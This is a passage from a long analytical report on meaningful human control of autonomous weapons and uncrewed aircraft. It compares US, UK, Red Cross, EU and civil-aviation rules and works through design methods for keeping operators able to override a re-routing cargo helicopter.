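- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming.

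The radar hunter fits none of them, because it initiates attacks on its own and uses explosives. The exemption for bases is understandable, since a defender may have only seconds to respond, but the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were also assigned to missile defence. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles, which the 2012 directive lacked, is broader because it does not require the attack to be especially fast or large. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements on interfaces, testing and legal review.

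The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 text did not let the waiver cover the review's legal check. The 2023 text omits that restriction, although it separately requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they acquire or modify.

### What the commander decides and what the aircraft decides

For the area search, the decisions divide as follows:

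| The commander, before launch | The aircraft, after launch |
|---|---|
| Which type of radar it may attack | Whether a signal comes from that type |
| Which 300 square kilometres it may search | Its route, and so which radar it meets first |
| A limit of 40 minutes | The moment of attack |
| How many radars it may attack | Which ones, if it finds more |
| Where it must not attack, and how much harm to expect near likely sites | Whether a radar is outside the forbidden places |

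No one in either column checks whether people have gathered beside the radar since launch. The receiver detects only radio signals, so a radar beside a hospital gives the same reading as one in a field. An operator could make that check if the link works and the aircraft carries a camera. Otherwise, the commander's estimate from before launch must still be accurate at the time of the attack.

The limits on area and time help to determine whether it does. Suppose that something which would make an attack wrong, such as a column of refugees stopping next to a radar, happens somewhere in the search area once every 20 hours on average. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one during the flight is:

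1 − e^(−hours ÷ 20)

The result is about 3 per cent for a 40-minute search and 26 per cent for a six-hour one. Halving the area would roughly halve the rate. The rate is invented, and the aircraft might be nowhere near the refugees when they stop, but the example shows why a commander can exercise real control by choosing a small area and a short time, and loses much of that control by approving a long search.

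The state of the link changes the answers to the five questions considerably:

| Question | While the link works | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| What may the function do? | Attack any radar of the chosen type within the limits | The same, unless the design or the order forbids it |
| Who can stop it? | The operator, with an abort command | Nobody, though the limits still apply |
| How long do they have? | From the first report of a radar until impact | No time at all |
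| What can they see? | The signal and its position, and video if there is a camera | Only the last report |
| Who answers for the result? | The commander for the limits; the operator for an attack they could have recognised as wrong and stopped | The commander for permitting attacks without a link; the developers if the aircraft misidentifies the radar |

### Can the decision before launch be enough?

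International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Some argue that a commander can meet these duties before launch, because soldiers have long used weapons they cannot recall. A cruise missile that flies 500 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour is in the air for nearly 38 minutes, about as long as the radar hunter, and nobody considers it unlawful merely because the situation might change during the flight. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decide, and an air defence radar is a military objective by its nature. Software that recognises the radar reliably may also hit fewer wrong targets than a tired pilot under fire.

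The comparison with a cruise missile works better for time than for place. A cruise missile's commander knows which building it will hit and can study the surrounding streets. The radar hunter's commander has to judge every place in 300 square kilometres where a radar might be. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains, the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. Without that knowledge, it is hard to weigh the military advantage of an attack against the harm to civilians.

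Critics also cite a duty that continues after launch. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Supporters of control before launch can reply that neither fact can become apparent to a commander who has no link to the weapon. This reply is weak if the commander could have chosen a weapon that reports back, because the duty to take feasible precautions also covers the choice of weapon.

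Neither side is right in every setting. On an empty stretch of coast, with known radars and a 40-minute limit, a careful commander can foresee nearly everything that might matter. Near a town whose residents are fleeing, a commander giving the same order would have to guess where they will be. The limits therefore have to be set to suit the place and the people in it, and a designer can help by preventing the aircraft from starting a search until someone has entered them.

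### Jamming and speed in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine jam the radio links of small attack drones, often in the last few hundred metres before the target. To counter this, engineers have equipped some drones with machine-vision software that follows a target after the operator has marked it on the video, so the drone can finish the attack without a link. Other drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the video and commands and is immune to radio jamming.

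With machine vision, the operator's judgment comes shortly before impact. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour that locks on from 500 metres away will arrive in:

500 ÷ 27.8 ≈ 18 seconds

If the link fails, the operator can no longer call off the attack, but much less can change in 18 seconds than in 40 minutes. Under the US definitions, such a drone would be semi-autonomous because a person chose the individual target. The cable lets the operator exercise judgment until impact, although it limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Both methods are evidence that an army can cope with jamming without letting machines select targets.

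They are much weaker evidence on whether human review still works at a high tempo. An operator who marks one vehicle after another from a few seconds of shaky video may be approving targets without really examining them. A high hit rate would not show that the review works, since a drone can accurately hit the wrong vehicle. Better evidence would be how many wrong targets operators reject as they work faster, but that figure is missing. A News notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks, so outsiders can seldom check an army's claim that a person reviewed the target.

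### The British and Red Cross positions

Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Involvement can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. A British commander could therefore argue that choosing the radar type, area and duration was enough, at least on the empty coast. Like "appropriate levels", the phrase leaves whoever assesses the context to decide what involvement is enough.

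The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 directive, published in November 2024, sets out how its staff must apply ethical principles to AI. The principles cover human responsibility, understanding of the system, reliability, and the reduction of bias and harm. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, which gives an investigator a named person to start with. JSP 936 covers AI in any defence use, from logistics to weapons, whereas the American directive applies only to autonomy in weapons, whatever software they use. A weapon that finds radars by matching their signals with conventional methods therefore clearly falls under the American rules, but less clearly under JSP 936.

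The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, wants binding international limits on autonomous weapons. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), it calls for a ban on those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and for restrictions on all others. Its 2021 position would restrict the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and would allow use only where no civilians are present. It would also require that people be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it.

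The radar-hunting weapon might satisfy the restrictions on target, area and duration, since it is built to attack equipment. If it lost its link, it would fail the requirement that people be able to switch it off, unless it then stopped attacking. The engineering requirements of the Red Cross and the Pentagon overlap considerably, since both want limits on time and area and a way to switch the weapon off. But the American rules allow more exceptions, and a deputy secretary can waive part of the rules.

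### Two more years in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Before the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of possible rules but left open whether the rules would be binding. A 2025 working draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the British and American terms without making either more precise.

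Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Over the next two years, the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

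The conference settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", and the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, considered it a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

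Support for a treaty is wider outside Geneva. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. They cannot override the consensus rule in Geneva, but they could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Such a treaty could begin sooner and set stricter limits, but it would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined.

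## How civil and defence approaches differ

Civil and defence approaches are fairly close on flight safety but far apart on the use of force. Armed forces largely use methods borrowed from civil aviation to decide whether an aircraft carrying an autonomous weapon is safe to fly. The rules debated in Geneva and Washington instead concern what the weapon may attack.

| | Civil aviation | Defence |
|---|---|---|
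| Harm to be prevented | Accidents that hurt people aboard, in other aircraft or on the ground | The same accidents, attacks on the wrong people, and failure to stop an enemy |
| Who approves the system | A civil authority such as EASA or the FAA | A military airworthiness authority for flight; lawyers and senior officials for weapons |
| Numerical safety targets | Standard figures for airliners | Targets for flight, often set project by project; none for weapons in the US directive |
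| Evidence required | Development evidence matched to the severity of a failure | Similar evidence for flight; legal review and realistic trials for weapons |
| Human role | A pilot in command, who may break rules in an emergency | Commanders and operators who judge the use of force, sometimes only before launch |
| Conditions of use | Traffic that cooperates under common rules | An enemy who hides, jams and deceives |
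| Publication of accident findings | Normally a full public report | Often a summary or nothing |
| Who is held responsible | The pilot in command and the airline, with the manufacturer answering for the design | Commanders and the state, with named officers answering for flight risk in Britain |

### Harm, targets and an enemy

A civil designer can often make a cautious action the default. If a delivery drone's software has low confidence in its output, the drone can land or turn back with little harm. An air defence battery that holds its fire may let a missile through, so neither firing nor waiting is a safe default.

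The usual civil target for a catastrophic failure on a large airliner is less than one in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. The expected number of such failures from any one cause is then:

90,000,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.09

Most fleets would therefore never experience that failure. The calculation assumes that equipment fails at a steady rate and that nobody is trying to make it fail.

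An enemy invalidates that assumption. Suppose recognition software misses one military vehicle in 100 during trials. If the enemy finds a netting pattern that defeats it, the software may miss nearly every vehicle the following week, even though it has not changed. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, does not have this problem in ordinary traffic because the crews of other aircraft want their transponders to reply correctly.

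### A regulator inside the ministry

Britain's civil air law exempts military aircraft from most of its provisions. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA01* (2024), which sets out the principles of British military air regulation, the Ministry of Defence must instead achieve outcomes "at least as good as" those the law requires, so far as is reasonably practicable. Risks to life must be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the authority to weigh a safety measure's drawbacks, including expense and lost military capability, against its benefit.

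The authority is part of the Ministry of Defence but independent of the people who buy and fly the aircraft. A civil regulator is formally more separate from the organisations it oversees, but that does not guarantee an independent check. The FAA, for example, delegated its review of the safety documents for the 737 MAX's stabiliser function to a unit of Boeing.

Military regulators rely heavily on civil work for software that learns from data. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) directs applicants to EASA's guidance and to a standard that the civil industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE are drafting. It recommends that early systems operate within a defined operational domain and use models that are fixed after training on high-quality data. Conventional safety monitors should limit what the whole system can do. For drones that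 do not need full certification, the Authority suggests manual overrides and "kill" switches when there is not enough evidence to support software that adapts in flight.

The notice also calls for clearly defined performance targets but gives no figure. If machine learning replaces older software or a human decision, the existing target may still apply, and the new system would have to perform at least as well. This is sensible where someone has measured the old performance, but harder to apply to a judgment that pilots have always made and nobody has measured.

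American practice leaves more to each project. The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) warns that learning software typically does not meet some of the service's usual expectations for safety-critical code. Project offices may need special architectures and tailored airworthiness criteria. A tailored criterion can suit an unusual aircraft better than a general one, but managers of a project that is late and over budget have a reason to make it lenient.

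Regulators treat uncrewed aircraft separately because a crash cannot kill a crew. Captain Joe Dransfield, an officer at the British authority, explains in *Drone Regulations* that the authority stopped applying crewed-aircraft rules to drones early on and matched the requirements to the risk. People on the ground and in other aircraft still need protection, so a heavy drone over a city faces far more scrutiny than a hand-launched one over a firing range.

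Airworthiness engineers check that a missile leaves the aircraft cleanly. A weapons review, required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, assesses whether a force may lawfully use it. Reviewers generally consider three things: whether a treaty or customary law forbids the weapon, whether its normal use would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. They can approve it with conditions, such as a ban on use near towns. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but runs its own reviews.

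### Outside the AI Act, sometimes temporarily

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act's preamble justifies this on the grounds that member states are responsible for national security and that international law is the better framework for lethal force. The exclusion depends on how a system is used. Under recital 24, also reproduced by Mishcon, a military system used for civilian or humanitarian purposes, even temporarily, comes within the Act.

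According to EASA, the EU's basic aviation regulation does not cover aircraft while they carry out military, police, firefighting, search and rescue or similar work for a state. An air force drone used for a week to search for flood victims could therefore have a humanitarian purpose under the AI Act but still be outside EASA's rules. Even for civil aircraft, the Act's requirements apply mainly through aviation rules, so it is unclear who would check the drone's software during the search.

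A state can avoid some of this by opting in. EASA's *What is the opt-in for state operations/ aircraft?* describes how a country may put its state aircraft under the civil rules. The aircraft then benefit from mutual recognition of certificates, move more easily between countries and may sell for more. Even after opting in, an aviation certificate does not serve as a weapons review.

Security work is another uncertain case. A commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, points out that the exclusion covers national security but not public security, and that the two are hard to distinguish. A border patrol drone could serve either purpose, depending on whether it is looking for soldiers or smugglers.

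### Direct control and control by design

The two sectors also divide human control differently between design and operation. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares American rules for autonomous weapons with those for driverless cars. It distinguishes *direct control*, in which a person operates a system or can override it while it is running, from *control by design*, in which people determine its behaviour beforehand through design, testing and legal requirements. For example, a remote pilot's abort command is direct control, and a geofence is control by design.

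Control by design also includes ethical choices about what a system should do when every option does harm. Firlej and Taeihagh discuss a car that cannot avoid a crash. In aviation, engineers make the same kind of choice when they decide whether a failing drone should ditch in a lake or risk crossing a road.

Firlej and Taeihagh argue that American defence policy sometimes reduces human control to control by design, and defines even that so narrowly that it gives little confidence that human judgment will be "appropriate". Their two main reasons are that the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 never defined the appropriate level of human judgment, and that it allowed a waiver for "urgent military operational need", a term it also left undefined. On their reading, the waiver removed every requirement except the legal review.

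The first reason is sound, and the directive's 2023 text did not fix the problem. A legal review is also a poor substitute for the missing definition, because a weapon can pass all three of the review's usual tests even if its operator cannot understand its display.

That reading of the waiver in the 2012 directive is probably too broad. The waiver appeared in the part on approval by senior officials, while the duty to test weapons was in a separate part. A weapon that skipped the senior review would still have needed testing, although fewer people would have been in a position to notice poor testing.

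Firlej and Taeihagh also treat as direct control a clause that required a weapon to end an attack, or seek further input, if it could not finish in the intended time. The clause fits better under control by design, because a weapon built to stop when a timer runs out will do so even if nobody is watching. Classifying it as design makes the defence rules on design somewhat stronger than Firlej and Taeihagh suggest, and the guarantee of a working override weaker.

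The defence directive required designs that leave room for human judgment, whereas federal guidance on driverless cars no longer assumed a human driver, and several states had dropped the requirement for one. California came closest to the military approach by requiring a link to a remote operator. Firlej and Taeihagh used documents from 2012 to 2018 and did not study aircraft. Civil aviation has kept a person with legal authority over each flight, so its standard is harder for defence to meet than the one for cars.

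### A pilot in command on the ground

In an emergency that needs immediate action, American rules let the pilot in command break any flight rule as far as the emergency requires, and the FAA can ask for an explanation afterwards. The company running the flight has no such power. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, written by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for a committee of the American standards body ASTM, examines what happens to this arrangement when software does the flying.

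A pilot aboard an aircraft usually has authority, responsibility and accountability. *Authority* is the power to make decisions or give orders, *responsibility* is the duty to carry out a task, and *accountability* is the obligation to answer for what was done. People can delegate authority and responsibility to software, but only a person or an organisation can be accountable.

Software can take over control of an aircraft, moving the rudder and following the route, without taking command of it. Command includes deciding to abandon the route, or to break a rule when obeying it would be more dangerous.

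For example, a remote pilot might be supervising eight delivery drones when one begins to lose battery power. The only open ground within reach is a field inside a no-fly area. If the radio link works and the pilot notices in time, the pilot can send the drone to the field, much as a pilot aboard would, and explain the decision later. If two drones fail at once, the pilot has the same legal power over both but may have time to redirect only one.

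When the link is down, the pilot cannot make the decision. Blanks and colleagues suggest that companies might write contingency actions in advance and have the regulator approve them as procedures. The drone could then enter the no-fly area under stated conditions, such as having less than two minutes of battery left and no other landing site. This would work well for foreseen emergencies, but the pilot's emergency authority is most valuable in unforeseen ones. Blanks and colleagues leave open whether software should ever have that authority.

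Blanks and colleagues think accountability should stay with the company that runs the flights, because it buys, configures and maintains the software. They compare this to an airline that hires another firm to overhaul an engine and remains answerable for the work. The comparison is good only up to a point, because an airline can inspect an overhauled engine, but a drone company may be unable to examine a supplier's trained model or change how it behaves. Blanks and colleagues therefore want standards that require manufacturers to make their software transparent and configurable enough for the company to oversee it.

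Several of the paper's contributors work for companies that build or fly such aircraft, and much of the paper consists of open questions. The way it assigns accountability is still easier to defend than holding a remote pilot accountable for every drone on the screen.

### After something goes wrong

International civil rules separate accident investigation from the assignment of blame and call for a public final report. American and French investigators could therefore openly dispute the Ethiopian findings on the 737 MAX, and engineers at other manufacturers could learn from both sides.

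Militaries publish their findings less consistently. The US Air Force typically runs a confidential safety investigation of a serious accident and a separate one whose report it can release. Britain's Military Aviation Authority links from its website to service inquiries and annual air safety reports. But the two public accounts of how a Patriot missile hit an F/A-18 in 2003 still contradict each other on the basic sequence of events.

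Some secrecy is justified, since a full report on Patriot could show an enemy how to imitate a friendly aircraft. But a report can explain the causes of an accident without revealing the system's settings. The British summary on the lost Tornado stated that the criteria for classifying missiles were too broad, which is useful to other designers even without the exact values.

Responsibility is divided similarly. The Crown can be liable if a British military operator flies negligently, and individuals can face criminal charges for serious breaches of their duties. Under the authority's rules, "duty holders" at three levels of command must also manage the risk to life from the flying they oversee. The commander is responsible for an attack under the law of war, and the state may be too. These duties did not make clear who was responsible for the two Patriot shootdowns in 2003, and nobody was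 disciplined for either.

### One aircraft, two sets of tests

A dual-use aircraft has to satisfy both civil and defence requirements. Suppose a company sells a one-tonne drone that surveys floods for civil customers and carries a guided missile for an air force. The drone uses machine learning to navigate by camera when satellite signals fail, and to recognise vehicles on the ground.

| Function | Flood survey | Armed mission |
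|---|---|---|
| Navigation | The civil authority examines whether the drone keeps to its route and away from other aircraft | The military airworthiness authority examines the same, often with the same evidence |
| Vehicle recognition | Little flight-safety evidence, because a mistake does not affect the flight | Weapons testing and legal review, because a mistake may select the wrong target |
| Missile release | None | Airworthiness engineers check that it is safe for the aircraft; weapons reviewers check that its use can be lawful |

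In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority decides whether a military aircraft's navigation equipment complies, and the defence standard for airworthiness includes EASA requirements (Military Aviation Authority, 2025). The company can therefore reuse much of its navigation evidence.

The recognition software is harder to transfer from civil to defence use. Software that finds most of the stranded cars in a flood is useful, and rescuers can ignore a false alarm. The same error rate could be unacceptable in a defence system, where each detection is a possible target.

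The tests also count failures differently. Suppose the air force's drones fly 10,000 hours a year and launch 20 missiles. If navigation fails dangerously once in 100,000 flight hours and the recognition software picks the wrong vehicle in 1 per cent of attacks, the expected numbers per year are:

10,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1 navigation failures

20 × 0.01 = 0.2 wrong attacks

The wrong attacks are twice as frequent, although a figure per flight hour would make them look rare.

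The combination of functions can also be dangerous even when each passes its own test. A common civil standard for routes near airports requires an aircraft to stay within one nautical mile, or 1,852 metres, of its intended path for 95 per cent of the flight. A navigation error of 700 metres is well inside that limit. But suppose the commander has forbidden attacks within 500 metres of a hospital, and the drone finds a radar 100 metres from the hospital. If the drone calculates the radar's position from its own position, the error could place the radar 800 metres from the hospital, and the software would allow the attack.

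Neither the navigation test nor a vehicle recognition test would reveal this. Someone has to list every output the weapons function takes from the rest of the aircraft and set the accuracy an attack requires. An update to the navigation software must then trigger a new weapons test, even if the update does not affect flight safety.

### Civil methods for weapons

Civil assurance is worth bringing into weapons development mainly because it forces people to write down their assumptions. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds was badly wrong, but because it was recorded, investigators could find it, compare it with what the crews did and recommend a change. The American directive on autonomous weapons could require a similar figure for how long an operator needs to reject a target, and that figure would be just as useful in the face of enemy action.

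Assurance levels would also help, because the same model can label items on a training display or label targets, and its use on targets requires much stronger evidence that the labels are correct.

Civil statistics transfer less well. To show with about 95 per cent confidence that a weapon chooses the wrong target in fewer than 1 per cent of attacks, testers would need roughly:

3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 attacks without an error

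Running 300 trials is feasible in simulation, but the result covers only the decoys and camouflage tested, and an enemy will try others. Repeated testing against people paid to defeat the system can reduce this problem, though it cannot produce a failure rate as stable as an engine's. Waiting for better evidence may also lead to deaths if troops have no other defence. This is a fair argument for a waiver, provided that the waiver expires and someone signs to accept the risk.

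### Military methods for airliners and drones

Civil aviation could learn most from the American directive's requirement to test weapons against hostile action. Airliners near conflict zones already encounter jammed and false satellite signals, and anyone with a transmitter could interfere with a delivery drone. A civil test that covers only random equipment failures does not account for this deliberate interference.

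Limits on time and area help a commander keep some control over a weapon after launch, and similar limits would suit civil drones that lose their link. A survey drone could continue inside a marked area for ten minutes and then land. The company would name the person who approved those limits.

Civil aviation should not adopt the military's acceptance of risk. Service personnel accept dangers that airline passengers have not agreed to, and an ordinary delivery company has no need as urgent as stopping a missile. Physical limits also make some military techniques harder to use in civil aircraft. Auto GCAS can activate at the last moment because a fighter can pull up at 5 g, while large airliners typically have a design limit of 2.5 g. At the same speed, a 2.5 g pull-up needs about 2.7 times the radius, so an airliner's system would have to activate much earlier and would interrupt more pilots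 who were about to pull up themselves.

Defence needs can also loosen civil rules indirectly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a regulation on moving military equipment across the EU, which would also amend the basic aviation regulation. The amendment would let member states exempt innovative technologies, operating concepts and business models from detailed safety requirements that prevent their use. The European Transport Workers' Federation objected in *No backdoor changes to the safety of European aviation* (2026) that the exemptions were not limited to military transport.

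The text the federation quotes supports that objection. The federation is less convincing when it says the exemptions would have no clear limits, because the same text requires each one to preserve safety and to be no broader or longer than strictly necessary. Still, a drone company could use such an exemption for a purely commercial service, and the people living under its routes would have had little reason to follow a debate about moving military equipment.

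## How to specify a function so that control is kept

A specification for human control should consist of requirements that a design could fail to meet. The worked example is a cargo helicopter that re-routes itself around newly closed airspace, as Airbus's MQ-72C Lakota Connector did in October 2026. The requirements and most of the numbers are illustrative and do not come from Airbus.

### Five flights and a sudden no-fly zone

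Airbus is developing the MQ-72C, an uncrewed version of the UH-72 Lakota light military helicopter, to carry supplies for the US Marine Corps. Defense Daily's *Airbus Demos Unmanned Lakota For Army* reports that the company also demonstrated it to the Army in Huntsville, Alabama. A person supplies the flight plan, and onboard software handles the navigation. According to TechRadar's *'Autonomously commanded from up to 70 miles away'*, a restricted area appeared during one exercise and the helicopter rerouted around it. A safety pilot was aboard for the five flights but never had to take over.

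The helicopter carries two laser scanners and a camera, and Shield AI's Hivemind software interprets their data. Operators send commands by satellite from a ground station or a tablet. It is unclear how much of the re-routing uses machine learning, but the requirements for human control would be much the same regardless.

In another test, in September, a team more than 20 kilometres from the main ground station took control of the helicopter, commanded several autonomous manoeuvres and handed control back, according to Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026). In a spring test, an H145, the Lakota's commercial version, scanned a landing zone for obstacles and, if necessary, found another place to land.

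Nearly all of this information comes from Airbus and its partners. Five flights without a safety pilot taking over are also weak evidence of reliability. If the flights were independent, that result would be statistically compatible with takeovers being needed on up to 45 per cent of flights. The published accounts do not give the helicopter's warning time or say whether an operator could have refused the new route.

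A helicopter could leave its operator with almost no control and still meet a first-draft specification such as "The helicopter shall re-route itself around closed airspace, and the operator shall be able to override it."

### Who must see, predict and direct what

The sentence assigns re-routing to the software and overriding to the operator. Coactive Design starts instead from how people and machines depend on each other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010) introduced the approach and developed it further in *Coactive Design* (2014). In its interdependence analysis, designers go through a task step by step and identify who can do each step, who could help, and what each needs from the other. The person and the machine must each be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and influence it.

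| Step | What the software contributes | What a person contributes | Consequence for the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of a closure | Receives digital notices | May hear of a danger first, by radio | The operator can mark a forbidden area by hand |
| Find a route | Compares many routes quickly | Knows of events missing from the map | The screen shows the route and what lies under it before the turn |
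| Choose between a detour and a delay | Calculates time and fuel | Knows how urgent the cargo is | A person sets the priority |
| Fly the route | Controls the helicopter | Can order it to hold | The screen confirms that the order has arrived |

The third row shows a gap in the original sentence. Software that minimises distance might take a detour that saves fuel but delivers blood too late, and the operator could not correct this in advance.

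The analysis also shows where supervision creates work. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA paper on electric air taxis, describes a mismatch when one agent is allowed to perform an activity but another is responsible for the outcome, because the responsible agent must then monitor the first. If the helicopter changes its own route and the operator is responsible for the flight, the operator has the extra task of checking routes, which requires time and a suitable display.

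Johnson's team used Coactive Design in the 2013 DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated disaster-response contest, and came first. This is encouraging, but we cannot tell from one win how much was due to the method and how much to the engineers' skill.

### Commands that are dangerous when nothing is broken

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues, is a method for finding dangerous commands as well as broken parts. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what. They then examine each command for four ways it could cause harm and work out what might lead to each.

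| Problem | "Fly the new route" |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | The helicopter stays on the old route and enters closed airspace |
| The command itself is unsafe | The new route uses up the fuel reserve or crosses a field where another helicopter is landing |
| The timing or order is wrong | The helicopter turns before the operator can object, or before air traffic controllers know |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The helicopter rejoins the old route while the area is still closed, or keeps detouring after it reopens |

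The operator's override, examined the same way, has a serious flaw. If "override" means cancelling the new route, the helicopter goes back to the old one, which leads into closed airspace. The override should therefore make the helicopter hold in a safe place while someone chooses what to do. Commanding a hold is feasible at long range. AVweb's *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* reports that in November 2026 ground operators gave holding commands to a larger helicopter from more than 45 nautical miles away.

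Holding uses fuel, so the analysis leads to another limit. TWZ's *Airbus Unveils U145 Uncrewed Cargo Helicopter* gives the MQ-72C an expected cruising speed of 135 knots and a range of at least 350 nautical miles. Suppose 350 miles is the most it can fly, its destination is 300 miles away, and it must land with 20 minutes of fuel left. The distance available for detours is:

350 − 300 − (135 × 20 ÷ 60) = 5 nautical miles

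At cruise consumption, the helicopter could hold for only about two minutes before using its reserve. Long detours and holds are unsafe on such a flight, so the planner has to choose an alternative landing site before take-off.

The evidence for STPA consists largely of case studies in which analysts found hazards that other methods had missed. STPA does not estimate how likely a hazard is, and nobody can prove that its list of hazards is complete. It is useful here mainly because it examines the operator's commands as critically as the software's.

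### Decisions that can be made before take-off

Operators have little time to judge a new route in flight, so some decisions should come earlier. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, propose team design patterns, which are reusable ways of dividing work between people and machines. The researchers, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, mark which tasks are morally sensitive and when a person handles them. Several of their patterns could suit the helicopter:

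- the software flies while a person watches and takes over if a sensitive decision arises;
- a person makes the sensitive decisions beforehand, and the software works within them;
- a person decides beforehand and confirms the decision just before the software acts;
- the software recognises a sensitive situation and passes it to a person.

A planner has hours to think but cannot know everything that will happen, while an operator has current information but perhaps only seconds to decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and reserving real-time control for late changes.

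A planner could specify the areas the helicopter must never cross, the fuel reserve, the latest acceptable delivery time and a set of approved corridors. The software could then choose freely among those corridors. If none were open, it would hold and ask the operator.

Moral and technical tasks are harder to separate than the patterns suggest. Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as safety and privacy. By that definition, choosing a detour that delays a blood delivery by 20 minutes is a moral decision, even though it looks like ordinary navigation. A planner who marks only schools and hospitals as sensitive would miss it.

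The supporting experiment had only eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual rescue mission with dog-shaped robots. The researchers had not yet committed to any particular pattern, so the trial did not show that the patterns work. Some soldiers said control was important but should not mean approving many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when they could not tell what a robot was doing out of sight. Both findings are relevant to a helicopter 70 miles away and support making decisions early and displaying what the aircraft is doing.

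### Thirteen seconds of work in twelve

A veto is real only if there is enough time to use it:

available time > detection + understanding + decision + action + system response

Suppose the helicopter is cruising at 135 knots, or about 69.4 metres a second, when a closure appears. The software proposes a route that crosses a playing field 2,040 metres ahead. The operator has just heard by radio that an ambulance helicopter is about to land there, and nobody has entered this into the system.

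The operator must order a hold. If the helicopter brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs the following distance to stop:

69.4² ÷ (2 × 2) ≈ 1,205 metres

That leaves 835 metres, which the helicopter covers in about 12 seconds. The operator needs 2 seconds to notice the new route, 5 to understand where it leads, 3 to decide and 1 to press the button. The command takes another 2 seconds to reach the helicopter and take effect:

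2 + 5 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 13 seconds

The helicopter starts braking a second late and stops about 70 metres beyond the edge of the field. A log would show that the operator had a working override and used it, although the design made it impossible for the operator to stop the helicopter in time.

Gaining one second would not be enough, because 13 seconds is only one operator's time. If 13 seconds is the average and times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, 95 per cent of operators will finish within about 18 seconds. An operator supervising several aircraft may need much longer just to notice the problem, as the four-drone experiment showed.

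*Earlier warning* is the most direct remedy. To give six more seconds, the proposal would have to appear about 420 metres further from the field. This works if the closure notice arrives in time, but no display can give early warning of an area that closes just in front of the helicopter. Looking further ahead can also produce more alerts about routes the helicopter would never have flown.

A *safe default* removes the need for a quick answer. The helicopter begins to hold unless the operator approves the new route, so a slow response causes a delay instead of a dangerous flight. If the airspace to the side is clear, circling instead of braking would give the operator about 17 seconds, because a turn at 30 degrees of bank has a radius of about 850 metres, considerably less than the distance needed to stop. But a circling helicopter uses fuel and is an easier target in a war zone.

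*Moving the decision to planning* gives people the most time. A planner who knows that ambulances often use the field can exclude it before take-off. If the ambulance flight is unexpected, though, the planner has no reason to exclude the field.

This helicopter needs a combination of remedies. The planner should exclude known dangers and approve corridors, and the software should propose a route as soon as a closure notice arrives. If no one replies, the helicopter would fly the new route only if it lies entirely within an approved corridor. Otherwise, it would hold. The operator should also be able to mark the playing field as forbidden when they hear about the ambulance, before any route crosses it.

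### People beyond the console

The planner is one of several people who influence the helicopter without operating it. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) offers a way to find the others. Its framework has three layers: the machine and those who operate or supervise it; the machine's designers, its users' training and its surroundings; and government, regulators and society.

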